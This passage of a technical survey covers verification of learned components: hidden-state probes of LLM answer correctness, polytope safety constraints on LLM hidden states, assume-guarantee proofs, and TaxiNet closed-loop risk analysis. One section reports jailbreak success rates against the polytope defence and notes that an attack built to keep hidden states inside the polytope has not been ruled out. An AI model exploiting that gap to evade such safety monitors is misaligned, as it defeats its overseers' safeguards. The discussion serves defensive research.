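Ordinary clustering, which ignores labels, tends to group hidden states by something other than correctness. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof et al., 2025) plotted hidden states from seven datasets and found that most tasks formed their own clusters, while the difference between right and wrong answers was secondary. *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies via Internal State Analysis* (2026) applied k-means to hidden states from many layers and measured the share of false answers in each cluster. It found no clear pattern, though the share was slightly higher in two clusters. A plot of the hidden states mostly showed how they change from layer to layer, so the clusters may have reflected depth.

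A tight cluster of correct answers can also be misleading. *Silence the Judge* (2026) found that, on school mathematics problems, 913 correct traces were on average 0.249 from their centre, while 34 incorrect ones were on average 1.029 away. But with 27 correct traces for every incorrect one, the centre was bound to lie among the correct ones. On a problem that the model usually gets wrong, the wrong answers would probably form the core. Being near the centre is evidence that an answer agrees with the majority, which is useful only where the majority is right.

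A classifier trained on labelled examples can separate right answers from wrong ones, but it seldom works on a different kind of task. Azizian and colleagues trained a linear classifier of correctness on each dataset. The classifiers for three sets of factual questions worked on one another's data, but there was no such transfer for biology and mathematics. Training on all the other tasks together did not solve the problem.

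In *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026), a preprint since retitled *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues averaged the difference between the hidden states for right and wrong answers over 50 questions. The resulting direction distinguished right from wrong answers on other factual questions, but not on a test of common misconceptions. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) reports that, across five models, classifiers of false answers had an average AUROC of 0.783 on the subject they were trained on and 0.563 on other subjects, with classifiers trained on code scoring 0.507 on other subjects.

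Some of the loss may come from the choice of measurement. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) compared a model that uses only the movement of hidden states, as CLUE does, with one that also uses their location. Adding location improved transfer in 47 of 48 combinations of training and test data. Still, a sensible guard would check that a hidden state lies in the cluster of a task with labelled examples before applying that task's boundary.

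Even on a familiar task, hidden states may add little to the information in the prompt and the model's outputs. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, built a detector from the prompt, the answer, its token probabilities and the agreement between repeated answers. Adding hidden states raised its AUROC by about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice ones. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that hidden states improved on prompt-only baselines by at most three percentage points, which was within the noise. It suggests that a model's hidden states must encode whether it will refuse, because that is its own decision, but need not encode whether its answer is correct, because that depends on the world.

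### Safe regions under attack

Harmfulness may be easier to locate than correctness, since it depends mostly on the text. Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, define a safe region as a polytope, a flat-sided shape given by several linear inequalities:

φₖ · f ≤ ξₖ for k = 1, …, K.

Here f is a list of features that a small added layer computes from the hidden state. Training on safe and unsafe examples sets the directions φₖ and thresholds ξₖ. Between 20 and 30 inequalities were usually enough. If the hidden state leaves the polytope while the model is writing, the method moves it to a nearby point that meets or nearly meets the inequalities before the model chooses its next token.

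| Model | Accuracy in telling safe from unsafe | Attacks that succeed without the method | Attacks that succeed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 91.2% | 12.9% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-8B | 90.8% | 55.8% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 84.0% | 27.6% | 11.8% |

The attack figures are averages over nine methods of getting a model to produce harmful text. Chen and colleagues trained each polytope on three of these, so the results include types of attack it was not trained on. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed. However, the polytope method often made Ministral's output incoherent under attack, so some attacks may have failed only for that reason.

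The table is evidence that these attacks succeed less often when the hidden state is pushed back inside the polytope, but not that text is safe whenever the hidden state is inside. None of the nine attacks was designed to keep hidden states within the polytope, and without a proof, such an attack can't be ruled out. Chen and colleagues leave formal guarantees to future work.

In *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026) use k-means to choose the starting directions. They cluster features of unsafe hidden states, take one inequality from each centroid and train as before. Two inequalities were usually enough for each type of harm, compared with 5 to 25 from random starts on a small model. On that model, though, starting from k-means made the boundaries less accurate more often than it made them more accurate. On Qwen3.5-9B, accuracy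 was between 95% and 99% for each of 13 types of harm.

Those figures are for new examples from the same dataset. Uehara and colleagues also tried a polytope on Qwen2-1.5B with a separate set of 482 prompts. The share of harmful prompts blocked rose from 82.4% to 84.1%, while the share of harmless prompts allowed fell from 96.5% to 89.3%. They did not run any attacks. They refer to "robustness and utility guarantees" inherited from the earlier polytope, but Chen and colleagues had measured those properties without proving them.

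## From guarantees about regions to a proof about the whole system

A verified region guarantees which label a network gives to the inputs inside it. But whether a car stops in time also depends on its brakes, its speed and the road, and a single model that combines these with a large network is usually too big to check. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore split the system at the network's output, so engineers can check each side with tools suited to it.

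### The assume-guarantee rule

Let M₁ be the conventional part of the system, such as the brakes and the vehicle, and let M₂ be the network. P is the property that the whole system should have, and A is an assumption about the network's output. The simplest assume-guarantee rule is:

1. M₁ satisfies P whenever A holds.
2. M₂ satisfies A.
3. Therefore M₁ and M₂, running together, satisfy P.

Engineers can check the statement about M₁ without looking inside the network, because they have equations of motion and program code for the conventional parts. They can test P on these with a model checker, a program that explores every state a model can reach. The statement about M₂ does not mention P, so engineers don't have to work out what the network's weights imply about braking. The hard part is finding an A that is strong enough to ensure P but weak enough for the network to satisfy.

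The white paper explains the rule correctly in words but misprints the formula for the network as M₂ ⊨ true → P. It should be M₂ ⊨ true → A, where "true" means that M₂ needs no assumption. The printed formula would require the network to guarantee the car's speed by itself, and nothing would establish A.

### A car at a red light

The white paper applies the rule to an emergency braking system. A camera produces an image x, the network outputs a class for the traffic light in it, and the brakes respond. The system property is

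P: always, if x shows a red light, the car's speed reaches zero within 3 seconds.

The contract for the brakes and the vehicle has the same form, but starts from the network's output:

C₁: always, if Class = red, the car's speed reaches zero within 3 seconds.

For the network, each verified region ρ with centroid c and radius r supplies one guarantee:

C_ρ: ‖x − c‖ ≤ r ⇒ Class = Label(c).

The network's contract C₂ is the logical conjunction of all these guarantees, since the network satisfies every one of them, although the white paper calls it their "union".

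C₁ cannot hold without further conditions. Stopping from 50 kilometres an hour in 3 seconds takes a steady deceleration of 4.6 metres per second squared, which a car can manage on a dry road. Stopping from 120 kilometres an hour in the same time takes 11 metres per second squared, which is more than ordinary tyres provide. The contracts also treat the image and its class as simultaneous, so if the network takes 0.2 seconds to classify the image, only 2.8 seconds remain for braking. Păsăreanu and colleagues mention that P should also limit the distance to the light, but they leave this out for simplicity. An engineer could add all these conditions without changing the structure of the argument.

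The last step has a more serious problem. The white paper correctly concludes that the system satisfies P if M₁ satisfies C₁, M₂ satisfies C₂, and C₁ and C₂ together imply P, but C₁ and C₂ do not imply P. If an image of a red light lies outside every verified region, C₂ does not restrict its class, so the network may output green. C₁ does not apply to green, so the car may run the light even though both contracts hold.

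One way to close the gap is to assume coverage:

x shows a red light ⇒ x lies in a verified region whose label is red.

With this assumption the proof goes through, but no solver can check it, because it concerns which images the world will produce.

### The argument with a guard

Păsăreanu and colleagues do recommend run-time guards for inputs outside the regions, but they leave the guard out of the proof. Suppose it sits between the network and the brakes and sends them a signal. The repaired argument then has four premises:

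- **Brakes:** whenever the signal is red, the car stops within 3 seconds.
- **Network:** in every verified region, the class is the region's label.
- **Guard:** if x lies in a verified region, the signal is the network's class. Otherwise the signal is red.
- **Labels:** every image in a verified region has that region's label as its true label.

Suppose x shows a red light. If x lies outside every verified region, the guard sends red and the car stops. If x lies in a verified region, that region's label must be red, by the premise about labels. The network therefore outputs red, the guard passes it on, and the car stops. There are no other cases, so P holds.

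The argument fails without the premise about labels, which is the same-label hypothesis. If a "green" region contained an image of a red light, the image would pass the guard, and the proof about the network would guarantee the wrong output.

The proof about the network is less useful when the regions are balls around labelled examples. To check that x lies in a region, the guard has to find that region, and it could then send the region's label without running the network. P would then follow from the other three premises. Guards on activations avoid some of this redundancy, because the network has to compute the activations before the guard can check whether an input lies in the region.

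With the guard, low coverage no longer invalidates the proof that the car is safe in the sense of P, but it can make the car useless. Even a car that never moves satisfies P. C₁ requires a full stop after a single red signal, so if the camera takes ten images a second and 1% of them fall outside the regions, the guard will trigger a stop about every ten seconds. Stopping can also be dangerous, for instance on a motorway, so the fallback needs its own safety argument.

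### Full coverage with a few inputs

When a network has only a few inputs, engineers can test it at every point on a grid of input values. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, pair each network with a table that stores the right answer for every grid point the network gets wrong. The system checks the table first and runs the network only if the table has no entry. Listing the known bad inputs instead of the known good ones is sound here because the team tested every grid point in advance, so any point missing from the table has passed.

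They built this for HCAS and VCAS, simplified open-source relatives of ACAS Xu that give horizontal and vertical advice.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Inputs per network | 3 | 4 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Share the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks and tables | 4.8 MiB | 223 MiB |

The combined system matches the original lookup table at every grid point and rounds real inputs to the nearest one. HCAS has 41 values for each angle, so rounding can change an angle by up to 4.5 degrees if the values are evenly spaced. Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier version that also covered the space between grid points. Its developers divided a three-input slice of ACAS Xu into 304,000 boxes and used solvers to check each one.

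The benefit of using networks here is less clear. Christensen and colleagues compare their sizes with the 4 GiB of a much larger ACAS X table. A plain array with one byte per grid point would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, in both cases less than the combined system. They estimate that more compact storage would reduce VCAS to 20 MiB. The case for this design therefore depends on how well it scales to the full tables, which they have not tried.

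Coverage can also come out of the system proof itself. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, study a model of a car in a crosswind. At each step the wind changes by at most 1 unit, and the sensor misreads the car's sideways position by at most 0.25. A network takes the current reading s′ and the previous reading s, and outputs a change in sideways velocity. Its contract concerns a single box:

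|s′| ≤ 3.25 and |s| ≤ 3.25 ⇒ |network(s′, s) + 2s′ − s| < 1.25.

Write d for the quantity between the last pair of bars, e′ for the sensor error in s′ and e for the error in s. The equations of motion then give

next position = change in wind − 2e′ + e + d.

Its size is below 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 1.25 = 3. The next reading is therefore below 3.25, which is inside the box, so the contract applies again at the following step. If the car starts at rest in the centre of the road, the contract applies at every step, so the car stays within 3 units of the centre forever and needs no fallback. Daggitt and colleagues proved the car's safety in four theorem provers, programs that check every step of a mathematical proof.

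### Why balls of pixels cannot supply the coverage

Neither method scales to camera images. The 304,000 boxes are equivalent to dividing each of three inputs into about 67 intervals. Dividing five inputs as finely would need 1.4 billion boxes. The white paper's example of a colour image, 1,000 by 600 pixels, has 1.8 million values, and splitting each value's range in two would give a number of boxes with over 540,000 digits.

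The regions need to cover only the images that roads produce, which are a tiny fraction of all possible images, but balls cover even these poorly. Suppose camera noise has a standard deviation of 2 brightness levels out of 255. Two photographs of a motionless scene will then typically differ by about 14 levels in at least one of the 1.8 million values. Proofs for much smaller images usually allow changes of 2 to 8 levels, so the second photograph would fall outside a ball of that size around the first.

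A larger ball does not help. The same noise puts the two photographs about 16,000 apart in Manhattan distance, with each value scaled to between 0 and 1. A ball of that radius also contains every image made by completely repainting up to 5,300 pixels of the original, which is enough to turn a red traffic light green. A network that reads traffic lights correctly must give different labels within that ball, so it is impossible to prove that its label stays the same throughout.

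Some recent methods define regions by what happens in the scene. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) starts from object movements and works out how far they can change each pixel. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) divides the system's possible starting states into cells. It replaces the camera with a learned model that generates observations from the state and extra values representing variation that the state does not determine. A modest number of cells can cover every starting state. However, the proof applies to the learned model, so someone still has to show that the model can generate every observation the real camera might produce.

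### What TaxiNet would have to do

Another approach is to analyse the system without the network and derive what the network must do. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, compute the weakest assumption about the network's outputs under which the rest of the system satisfies P. "Weakest" means that the system satisfies P with any network that meets the assumption and violates P with any that does not.

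The case study is TaxiNet, the perception network in an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The 24-layer network takes a picture of the taxiway and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres and its angle to the centreline in degrees. A controller uses these estimates to steer. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centreline and within 35 degrees of its direction.

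The simplest version of the model has three positions (left, centre and right, with boundaries 2.7 metres from the centreline) and three headings (pointing left, straight and right, with boundaries at about 11.7 degrees). The network therefore has nine possible outputs, but the controller has only three commands.

| Estimated position and heading | Command |
|---|---|
| Left and straight; left and pointing left; centre and pointing left | Turn right |
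| Centre and straight; left and pointing right; right and pointing left | Go straight |
| Right and straight; right and pointing right; centre and pointing right | Turn left |

When an aircraft heading straight turns right, it moves one position to the right and then points right. A left turn from there straightens it. In the model, an error occurs if the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns further in a direction it already points.

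Păsăreanu and colleagues first confirm that the model is safe when every estimate is correct, so that any remaining danger comes from perception. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Combine the model of the controller and aircraft with P, and mark every state that breaks P as an error.
2. Work backwards. If a state can reach an error through steps that the network cannot influence, mark it as an error too.
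3. Merge states that the observable signals cannot tell apart. If any of the merged states is an error, the merged state counts as an error.
4. Allow every signal sequence that the model never produces, since it cannot do any harm.
5. Delete the error states and every transition into them. What remains is the weakest assumption.

The result for TaxiNet has seven states. The model contains no randomness and always starts in the centre, heading straight, so each state corresponds to one true position and heading.

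| True position and heading | Safe commands | Safe estimates out of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Centre, straight | Any | 9 |
| Left, straight | Straight or right | 6 |
| Centre, pointing left | Straight or right | 6 |
| Right, straight | Straight or left | 6 |
| Centre, pointing right | Straight or left | 6 |
| Left, pointing left | Right | 3 |
| Right, pointing right | Left | 3 |

There are seven states rather than nine because the aircraft never reaches the left side while pointing right, or the right side while pointing left. Suppose the network estimates that a centred, straight aircraft is pointing left. The controller turns right, so the aircraft moves to the right and points right. This is not yet an error, but to avoid one, the next estimate must be one of the three that lead to a left turn.

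### Errors that do no harm

A second algorithm turns the assumption into requirements on single images, which Păsăreanu and colleagues call local specifications. For each true state, it finds the estimates that lead to an error and requires the network to give a different one. One specification concerns an aircraft 2.7 to 8 metres to the right of the centreline and pointing 11.66 to 35 degrees to the right. The network may report the correct answer, "right and pointing right", or either "right and straight" or "centre and pointing right", because all three make the controller turn left.

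This greatly changes the network's score. The paper's appendix lists how often TaxiNet confuses each position and heading, and treats the two kinds of error as independent. By those figures, TaxiNet gets this state exactly right only 31% of the time, but 74% of its estimates meet the specification, and the other 26% are the ones that matter for safety. The industrial partner uses these specifications to help decide what to require of the network.

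If the network meets the specifications for every image, the assumption holds and the system satisfies P. Together, the specifications cover every image, because each one applies to all images taken in a given state. But the set of all images taken 5 metres to the right of a centreline has no formula that a solver could use, so Păsăreanu and colleagues consider a formal proof infeasible. Unlike in the red-light argument, it is clear what the network must do on every image, but nobody can prove that it does. Testing the network on fresh labelled images from each state would at least give an upper bound on how often it fails.

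### Finer grids, and a guard without the true position

Păsăreanu and colleagues repeated the computation with more positions, keeping three headings.

| Positions | Possible outputs | States in the model of controller and aircraft | States in the assumption | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 99 | 7 | 0.08 s |
| 5 | 15 | 261 | 13 | 0.13 s |
| 7 | 21 | 495 | 19 | 0.10 s |
| 15 | 45 | 2,151 | 43 | 0.14 s |
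| 31 | 93 | 8,919 | 91 | 0.40 s |
| 51 | 153 | 23,859 | 151 | 2.9 s |
| 101 | 303 | 92,709 | 301 | 82 s |

These times don't depend on the size of the network, because the computation doesn't involve the network. But going from 51 to 101 positions takes 28 times as long, so a fine grid for several quantities at once would soon become impractical to compute.

The assumptions in the table refer only to estimates so that they can serve as run-time guards. A guard cannot use the true position, because the system uses a network only where that position is unavailable. A condition on estimates alone is generally stricter than one that also refers to the true state. Suppose wind might have left the aircraft heading straight on either the left or the right side. A guard with access to the true side could allow a right turn from the left and a left turn from the right. A guard with access only to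 estimates would have to forbid both turns, since each is an error on one of the sides. If the aircraft might be on the left pointing left or on the right pointing right, no command would be safe in both cases, and the guard would have to reject every estimate. Păsăreanu and colleagues prove that observing fewer signals never permits more sequences, and note that the resulting condition may permit none.

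This loss does not arise in the TaxiNet model. Without wind or slipping, the commands since the start determine where the aircraft is, so the guard can track it without observing it. This also explains the regular sizes in the table. Each assumption has one state for every combination of position and heading that the aircraft can reach, and the number of states is always two less than the number of outputs. If the motion were uncertain, a guard would have to track sets of possible positions, and the number of sets can grow exponentially. The table is therefore weak evidence that the method scales to realistic aircraft.

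The grid causes a related problem. An aircraft 2.6 metres right of the centreline and one exactly on it count as being in the same position, although a slight drift to the right takes only the first over the cell's boundary. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) points out that existing perception models ignore this mismatch between the grid and continuous motion.

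To estimate how often TaxiNet would violate the condition on estimates, Păsăreanu and colleagues measured its error rates on 11,108 images and entered them into a probabilistic model checker. For both versions of the network they tested, the probability of a violation approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly for the more accurate version. The error rates in the appendix imply a violation within two estimates in about 8% of runs, within five in 27% and within ten in 49%. A guard that halts the aircraft at each violation keeps it safe, but the aircraft would seldom get far. The guard cannot safely be loosened, because every violation in this model is an estimate that would have taken the aircraft past its limits.

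A network whose output reflects its uncertainty might interrupt the aircraft less often. In a similar taxiing study with five positions and three headings, *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) has the network return a set of possible states instead of one. A shield then uses that set to restrict the controller's actions.

### Contracts for learned perception since 2025

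Much recent work keeps the form of the assume-guarantee rule but replaces the proof about the network with measurements. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) uses a perception contract, which assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of permitted outputs. One premise of the rule is that the contract is correct, meaning that every permitted output keeps the system within a chosen set of safe states. The other is that the network conforms to the contract, meaning that its output is permitted in every state and in all the weather and lighting conditions considered. Engineers have proved correctness for real designs, including a lane-keeping system, but they test conformance only on data.

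The true state x is unknown during operation, so Miao and colleagues use the contract in reverse. Given the network's output, they estimate which states could have produced it and act on the riskiest. If an estimated gap of 20 metres could mean a true gap of anywhere from 14 to 24, the car behaves as if the gap were 14. In driving simulations, this made 33 of 45 unsafe scenarios safe and journeys 2.8% longer on average. They attribute the 12 remaining failures to imperfect conformance, because the set of possible states, which they learned from data, sometimes left out the true one.

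Whether a network meets its contract can also depend heavily on conditions. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, found that TaxiNet estimates the heading correctly in 91% of bright images but only 54% of dark ones. A contract tested only on bright images would give no assurance in the dark. Watson and colleagues add that contracts cannot be used to measure how safe a system is once the network violates them, so the paper uses probabilities instead.

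*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the original plan of joining regional guarantees into one about the system. Its regions are boxes of true states, such as positions on a road, that together tile the whole state space. For each region, it uses conformal prediction to find a limit that the perception error should stay within throughout a run. Each limit has a small probability of failing, and these probabilities add up to at most 5%. A worst-case analysis then computes every state that the system could reach if all the limits hold, which gives a guarantee about the whole run with 95% confidence.

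Geng and colleagues tested this on a simulated car that relies on a camera to climb a hill. With seven regions, the computed ranges of reachable states were 21% narrower in total than with the best limits that varied by time instead of state. The computation took 256 hours instead of 48, because the analysis has to branch whenever the reachable states cross from one region into another. To limit the branching, they group similar branches with k-means and enclose each group in a larger set. As with TaxiNet, a change in lighting could invalidate the guarantee.

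*ScenicProver* (2025) defines a contract as an assumption and a guarantee, and counts a run as satisfying the contract if the guarantee holds or the assumption fails. If the assumption holds in only 1% of runs, a component that violates the guarantee in half of those runs still satisfies the contract with probability 99.5%. That probability means little unless one also knows how often the assumption holds, which is the coverage problem again.

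Contracts may also fail to fit together because a term means different things in two components. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) warns that contracts are not enough if the interfaces between components do not preserve meaning. In the red-light example, P concerns the light that governs the car's own lane. If annotators labelled each image by its most prominent light, a network could satisfy its contract by outputting green for the neighbouring lane's light while the car's own light was red. A solver would not detect this mismatch, because every formula would still be true as written.

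According to the same paper, contracts let engineers replace a component without checking the whole system again, provided the new component meets the old contract. For example, TaxiNet's weakest assumption was derived without using the network, so it stays the same however often Boeing retrains the network. Each new version would still need its own evidence that it meets the assumption.

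## Estimating the safety of a closed loop with a guarded network

One can measure how often TaxiNet errs and calculate how often those errors would take the aircraft off the taxiway, even though nobody can prove that it meets its requirements on every image of a taxiway. *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal et al., 2023) makes this calculation for TaxiNet alone and for TaxiNet with a run-time guard.

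### A table in place of the camera and the network

Their model replaces the camera and the network with a table that gives the probability of each estimate for each true state of the aircraft. The probabilities come from a confusion matrix, which counts how often each true state led to each estimate across 11,108 images. These are the counts for heading.

| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right | Total |
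|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 | 7,035 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 | 2,101 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 | 1,972 |

Dividing the first row by its total gives probabilities of 0.675, 0.304 and 0.021, so TaxiNet classifies a straight heading as left about 30% of the time. A second table covers position, which is divided into five cells, each 3.2 metres wide. The model treats errors in position and heading as independent.

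At each step, the model draws an estimate from the row for the true state, the controller turns the estimate into a command, and the aircraft moves. A probabilistic model checker then adds up the probabilities of all paths that end more than 8 metres from the centreline or more than 35 degrees from its direction. This takes less than 0.1 seconds for a horizon of 30.

For example, if TaxiNet estimates that a centred, straight aircraft is pointing left, the controller's correction leaves the aircraft pointing right. If TaxiNet then estimates "left" again (probability 0.107, third row), a second right turn could take the heading past its limit. The probability of both heading errors is 0.304 × 0.107, or about 3.3%. Many of these cases end harmlessly, because the controller goes straight instead of turning again if TaxiNet estimates that the aircraft is right of centre.

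TaxiNet never mistook a left heading for a right one in 2,101 images, so the table and the model give this error a probability of zero. But its true rate could be as high as about 0.14% (the 95% upper confidence bound). The error is dangerous because it can make an aircraft that already points left turn further left.

### What the guard changes

The guard is a set of rules about neuron values. Păsăreanu and colleagues learned these rules in the same way as the activation patterns described earlier. The rules are meant to identify images whose estimates are wrong by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. One rule has eight conditions on seven neurons. If an image matches a rule, the guard rejects it and the system takes another. After a set number of rejections in a row, the system aborts and hands control to a fail-safe, such as the pilot. The guard accepted 9,125 of the 11,108 images, or 82.1%.

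This changes the model in two ways. There is a new step, in which the guard accepts an image with probability 0.821 and otherwise asks for a retake. The table of errors also changes, because Păsăreanu and colleagues recompute it from the accepted images only. Each entry becomes

Pr(estimate | true state, guard accepts the image).

A conditional guarantee enters the model of the whole system through the new table, which gives how often each error occurs inside the region of activations that the guard defines. Because the guarantee is measured, it should be estimated on fresh data, like the error rates for clusters. Păsăreanu and colleagues had no access to TaxiNet's training data. If they learned the rules from the same 11,108 images that they used for the new table, the table makes the guard look better than it is.

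The guard can accept an estimate that is off by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. Such errors are probably common, since TaxiNet's average error over all the images is 1.185 metres in position and 7.86 degrees in heading, yet the guard rejects fewer than one image in five.

The model also uses the same acceptance rate of 82.1% in every state. Păsăreanu and colleagues mention that each state could have its own rate, which would matter if rejections were concentrated in a few states. For instance, if the guard rejected half the images when the aircraft was pointing right, three independent rejections in a row would have a probability of 12.5% there, instead of 0.6%.

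### How much the guard helps

Păsăreanu and colleagues show their results as graphs, but the tables and model code published with the study imply roughly the following probabilities for three moves by an aircraft that starts centred and straight.

| | Without the guard | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the taxiway | 0.91% | 0.40% |
| Turns too far | 1.7% | 0.76% |

The guard thus cuts both risks by more than half. The probability of an abort depends on how many consecutive rejections the system allows, and Păsăreanu and colleagues describe it as very small. If the images are independent, the probability of eight consecutive rejections is 0.179⁸, or about one in a million.

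Păsăreanu and colleagues consider a horizon of a few moves enough because a separate planner sets waypoints and the system only steers from one to the next. The risk therefore applies to each stretch of taxiway. If a route had ten stretches of three moves, and the aircraft began each one centred and straight, its chance of leaving the taxiway would be about 9% without the guard and 4% with it. An aircraft that arrived at a waypoint off-centre would start the next stretch in a worse position than the one assumed in the model. These risks are high for an aircraft, but the system is experimental, and Boeing was more interested in the trends than in the exact figures.

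The study also gives confidence intervals, because the entries in the table are estimates from a limited number of images. At confidence levels from 95% to 99%, the intervals stay below 4% for the probability of leaving the taxiway and below 6% for that of turning too far, and they are narrower with the guard. The tool that computes the intervals could not finish within two hours for horizons longer than the short one used here. It also ignores transitions that never occurred in the data, so the intervals don't account for errors like the one with a count of zero.

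Another source of error is that one probability has to represent a whole cell. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* addresses this in a study of automatic braking, where the chance of detecting an obstacle changes with distance. In its simulations, the chance is 62% at 30 metres and 38% at 40 metres. A single cell covering that range would have a recorded probability of about 50%, which is too optimistic for a car 40 metres away. The method therefore takes a Clopper–Pearson interval for each cell, with a Bonferroni correction, and widens it by the amount that a fitted curve changes within the cell.

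For a car that starts 50 metres from the obstacle at 20 metres per second, the resulting range contained the simulated probability of stopping safely at every cell width tested. Without the widening, the range contained that probability only when the cells were very small. Smaller cells have wider intervals because each contains fewer data points. The test favoured the method, because the simulated detector follows exactly the type of curve that the method fits. The proof that the range is cautious enough assumes that the curve captures how much a real detector varies within a cell.

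### Changes in lighting

Păsăreanu and colleagues state two assumptions, that the images are representative of operation and that their distribution stays fixed over time. Watson and colleagues tested the second assumption by splitting the same images into a bright set and a dark set. By their counts, when the aircraft is centred and straight and TaxiNet estimates its position correctly, it mistakes the heading for left in 4% of bright images and 55% of dark ones. The 30% in the original table is an average over these two conditions.

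They then computed the probability of an error, meaning an excessive deviation from the centreline, over two periods of 20 steps each without a guard. The aircraft starts centred and straight with a probability of at least 90%, and they assumed the worst case for the remaining probability.

| First 20 steps | Next 20 steps | Probability of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 3.0% |
| Bright | Dark | 32.3% |
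| Dark | Bright | 36.8% |
| Dark | Dark | 55.1% |
| Mixed | Mixed | 30.7% |

In the mixed case, the model draws the lighting again at every step, an assumption implicit in the original table. TaxiNet's overall heading accuracy of 70% implies that about 43% of the images are bright. If 43% of runs were bright throughout and the rest dark throughout, the average probability of an error would be about 33%, close to the mixed figure. The mixed table therefore gives a reasonable average over many runs, but it overstates the probability of an error tenfold on a bright day and greatly understates it on a dark one.

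Watson and colleagues also have a rule for lighting that changes in an unknown order. Suppose that from any starting distribution that meets some condition, each period has an error probability of at most ε and, if no error occurs, ends in a distribution that meets the condition again. Then k periods in any order have an error probability of at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. With ε at 5%, ten periods give a bound of 40%. (Their worked example has a slip. It has two states with error probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, and allows up to 70% of the probability in either. They give 0.15 as the bound for one period, but 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 is 0.17.)

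The rule covers only conditions for which somebody has collected images. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) propose a check to run before deploying the system in a new environment. They first build a model with an interval for each error probability and compute the worst result the intervals allow. They then collect data in the new environment and calculate, for each cell, the probability that the new error rates lie inside the old intervals. The result is a nested statement, such as 90% confidence that the system is safe in at least 95% of runs.

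The hard part is combining the cells. Peper and colleagues recommend taking the median, because cells with little data would otherwise lower the result. But if 51 cells out of 100 match the old intervals with 99% confidence and the other 49 do not match at all, the median is still 99%. Taking the lowest value is safer, but still not fully safe. If 100 cells each match with 99% confidence, independently, the chance that all of them match is only 37%. The median can help detect a change in the environment, but it does not support a guarantee about the whole system.

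### Retaking an image

The low abort probability also depends on assuming that each retake is independent of the image before it. Three rejections in a row would then have a probability of 0.179³, or about 0.6%. But images taken moments apart show nearly the same scene in the same light, so whatever made the guard reject the first is likely to be present in the second.

Suppose that glare affects one situation in ten, and that the guard rejects 90% of images with glare and 10% of the others. Overall, it still rejects 18% of images.

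| Rejections in a row | If every image is independent | If glare persists |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 18% |
| 3 | 0.6% | 7.4% |
| 8 | 0.0001% | 4.3% |

With a limit of eight, the system would abort about 40,000 times as often as the independent model predicts. An abort is supposed to be safe, so the main problem is that a pilot would have to step in far more often than planned.

Retakes can also make the table of errors inaccurate. In the example, images with glare make up about 1% of those that the guard accepts at the first attempt, and a table computed from single images would reflect that proportion. If the system tries up to eight times, more of the glare situations produce an accepted image, and their share of accepted readings rises to 6%. If TaxiNet is less accurate in glare even when the guard accepts the image, the real error rates will be higher than those in the table. The model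 also keeps the aircraft in the same state during retakes, whereas a real aircraft would keep rolling unless it stopped to wait for a good image.

Successive estimates that the guard accepts may also be related, but the model draws each one independently given the true state, so an error at one step does not make an error at the next more likely. According to *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020), overestimates of distance can be expected to be positively correlated from one moment to the next. *The missing link* (2021) presents a method for arguing that an automated car's perception is safe enough, which allows the relationship between single errors and sequences of errors to differ between operating conditions. For instance, interference from precipitation can cause a series of errors in the estimated position of an oncoming vehicle, and so a wrong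 estimate of its speed.

Such runs of errors can matter more than the average error rate. In simulations of a car following another vehicle, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that collisions became rarer as the detection rate rose to about 75%, but no rarer above that. The length of the longest gap in detection had a much larger effect. A confusion matrix contains no information about such gaps, because shuffling the images would not change it. Recording sequences of images along real taxi routes and counting how often one rejection or error follows another would supply this information.

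### Inconsistent advice in a safe loop

The TaxiNet study estimates a probability of failure. If a network has only a few inputs, it is possible to prove properties of the closed loop instead, as Irfan and colleagues showed for their collision-avoidance networks for small aircraft. Solvers found inputs that produced an unexpected advisory in every network tested, and for the worst network they proved the advisories consistent over only 67% of the tested volume.

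The proof about the loop works on cells of the state space:

1. Divide the intruder's possible positions and headings relative to the aircraft into 34.6 million cells.
2. For each cell, use a solver to find every advisory that the network might give somewhere in it.
3. Start with all the cells in which an encounter could begin.
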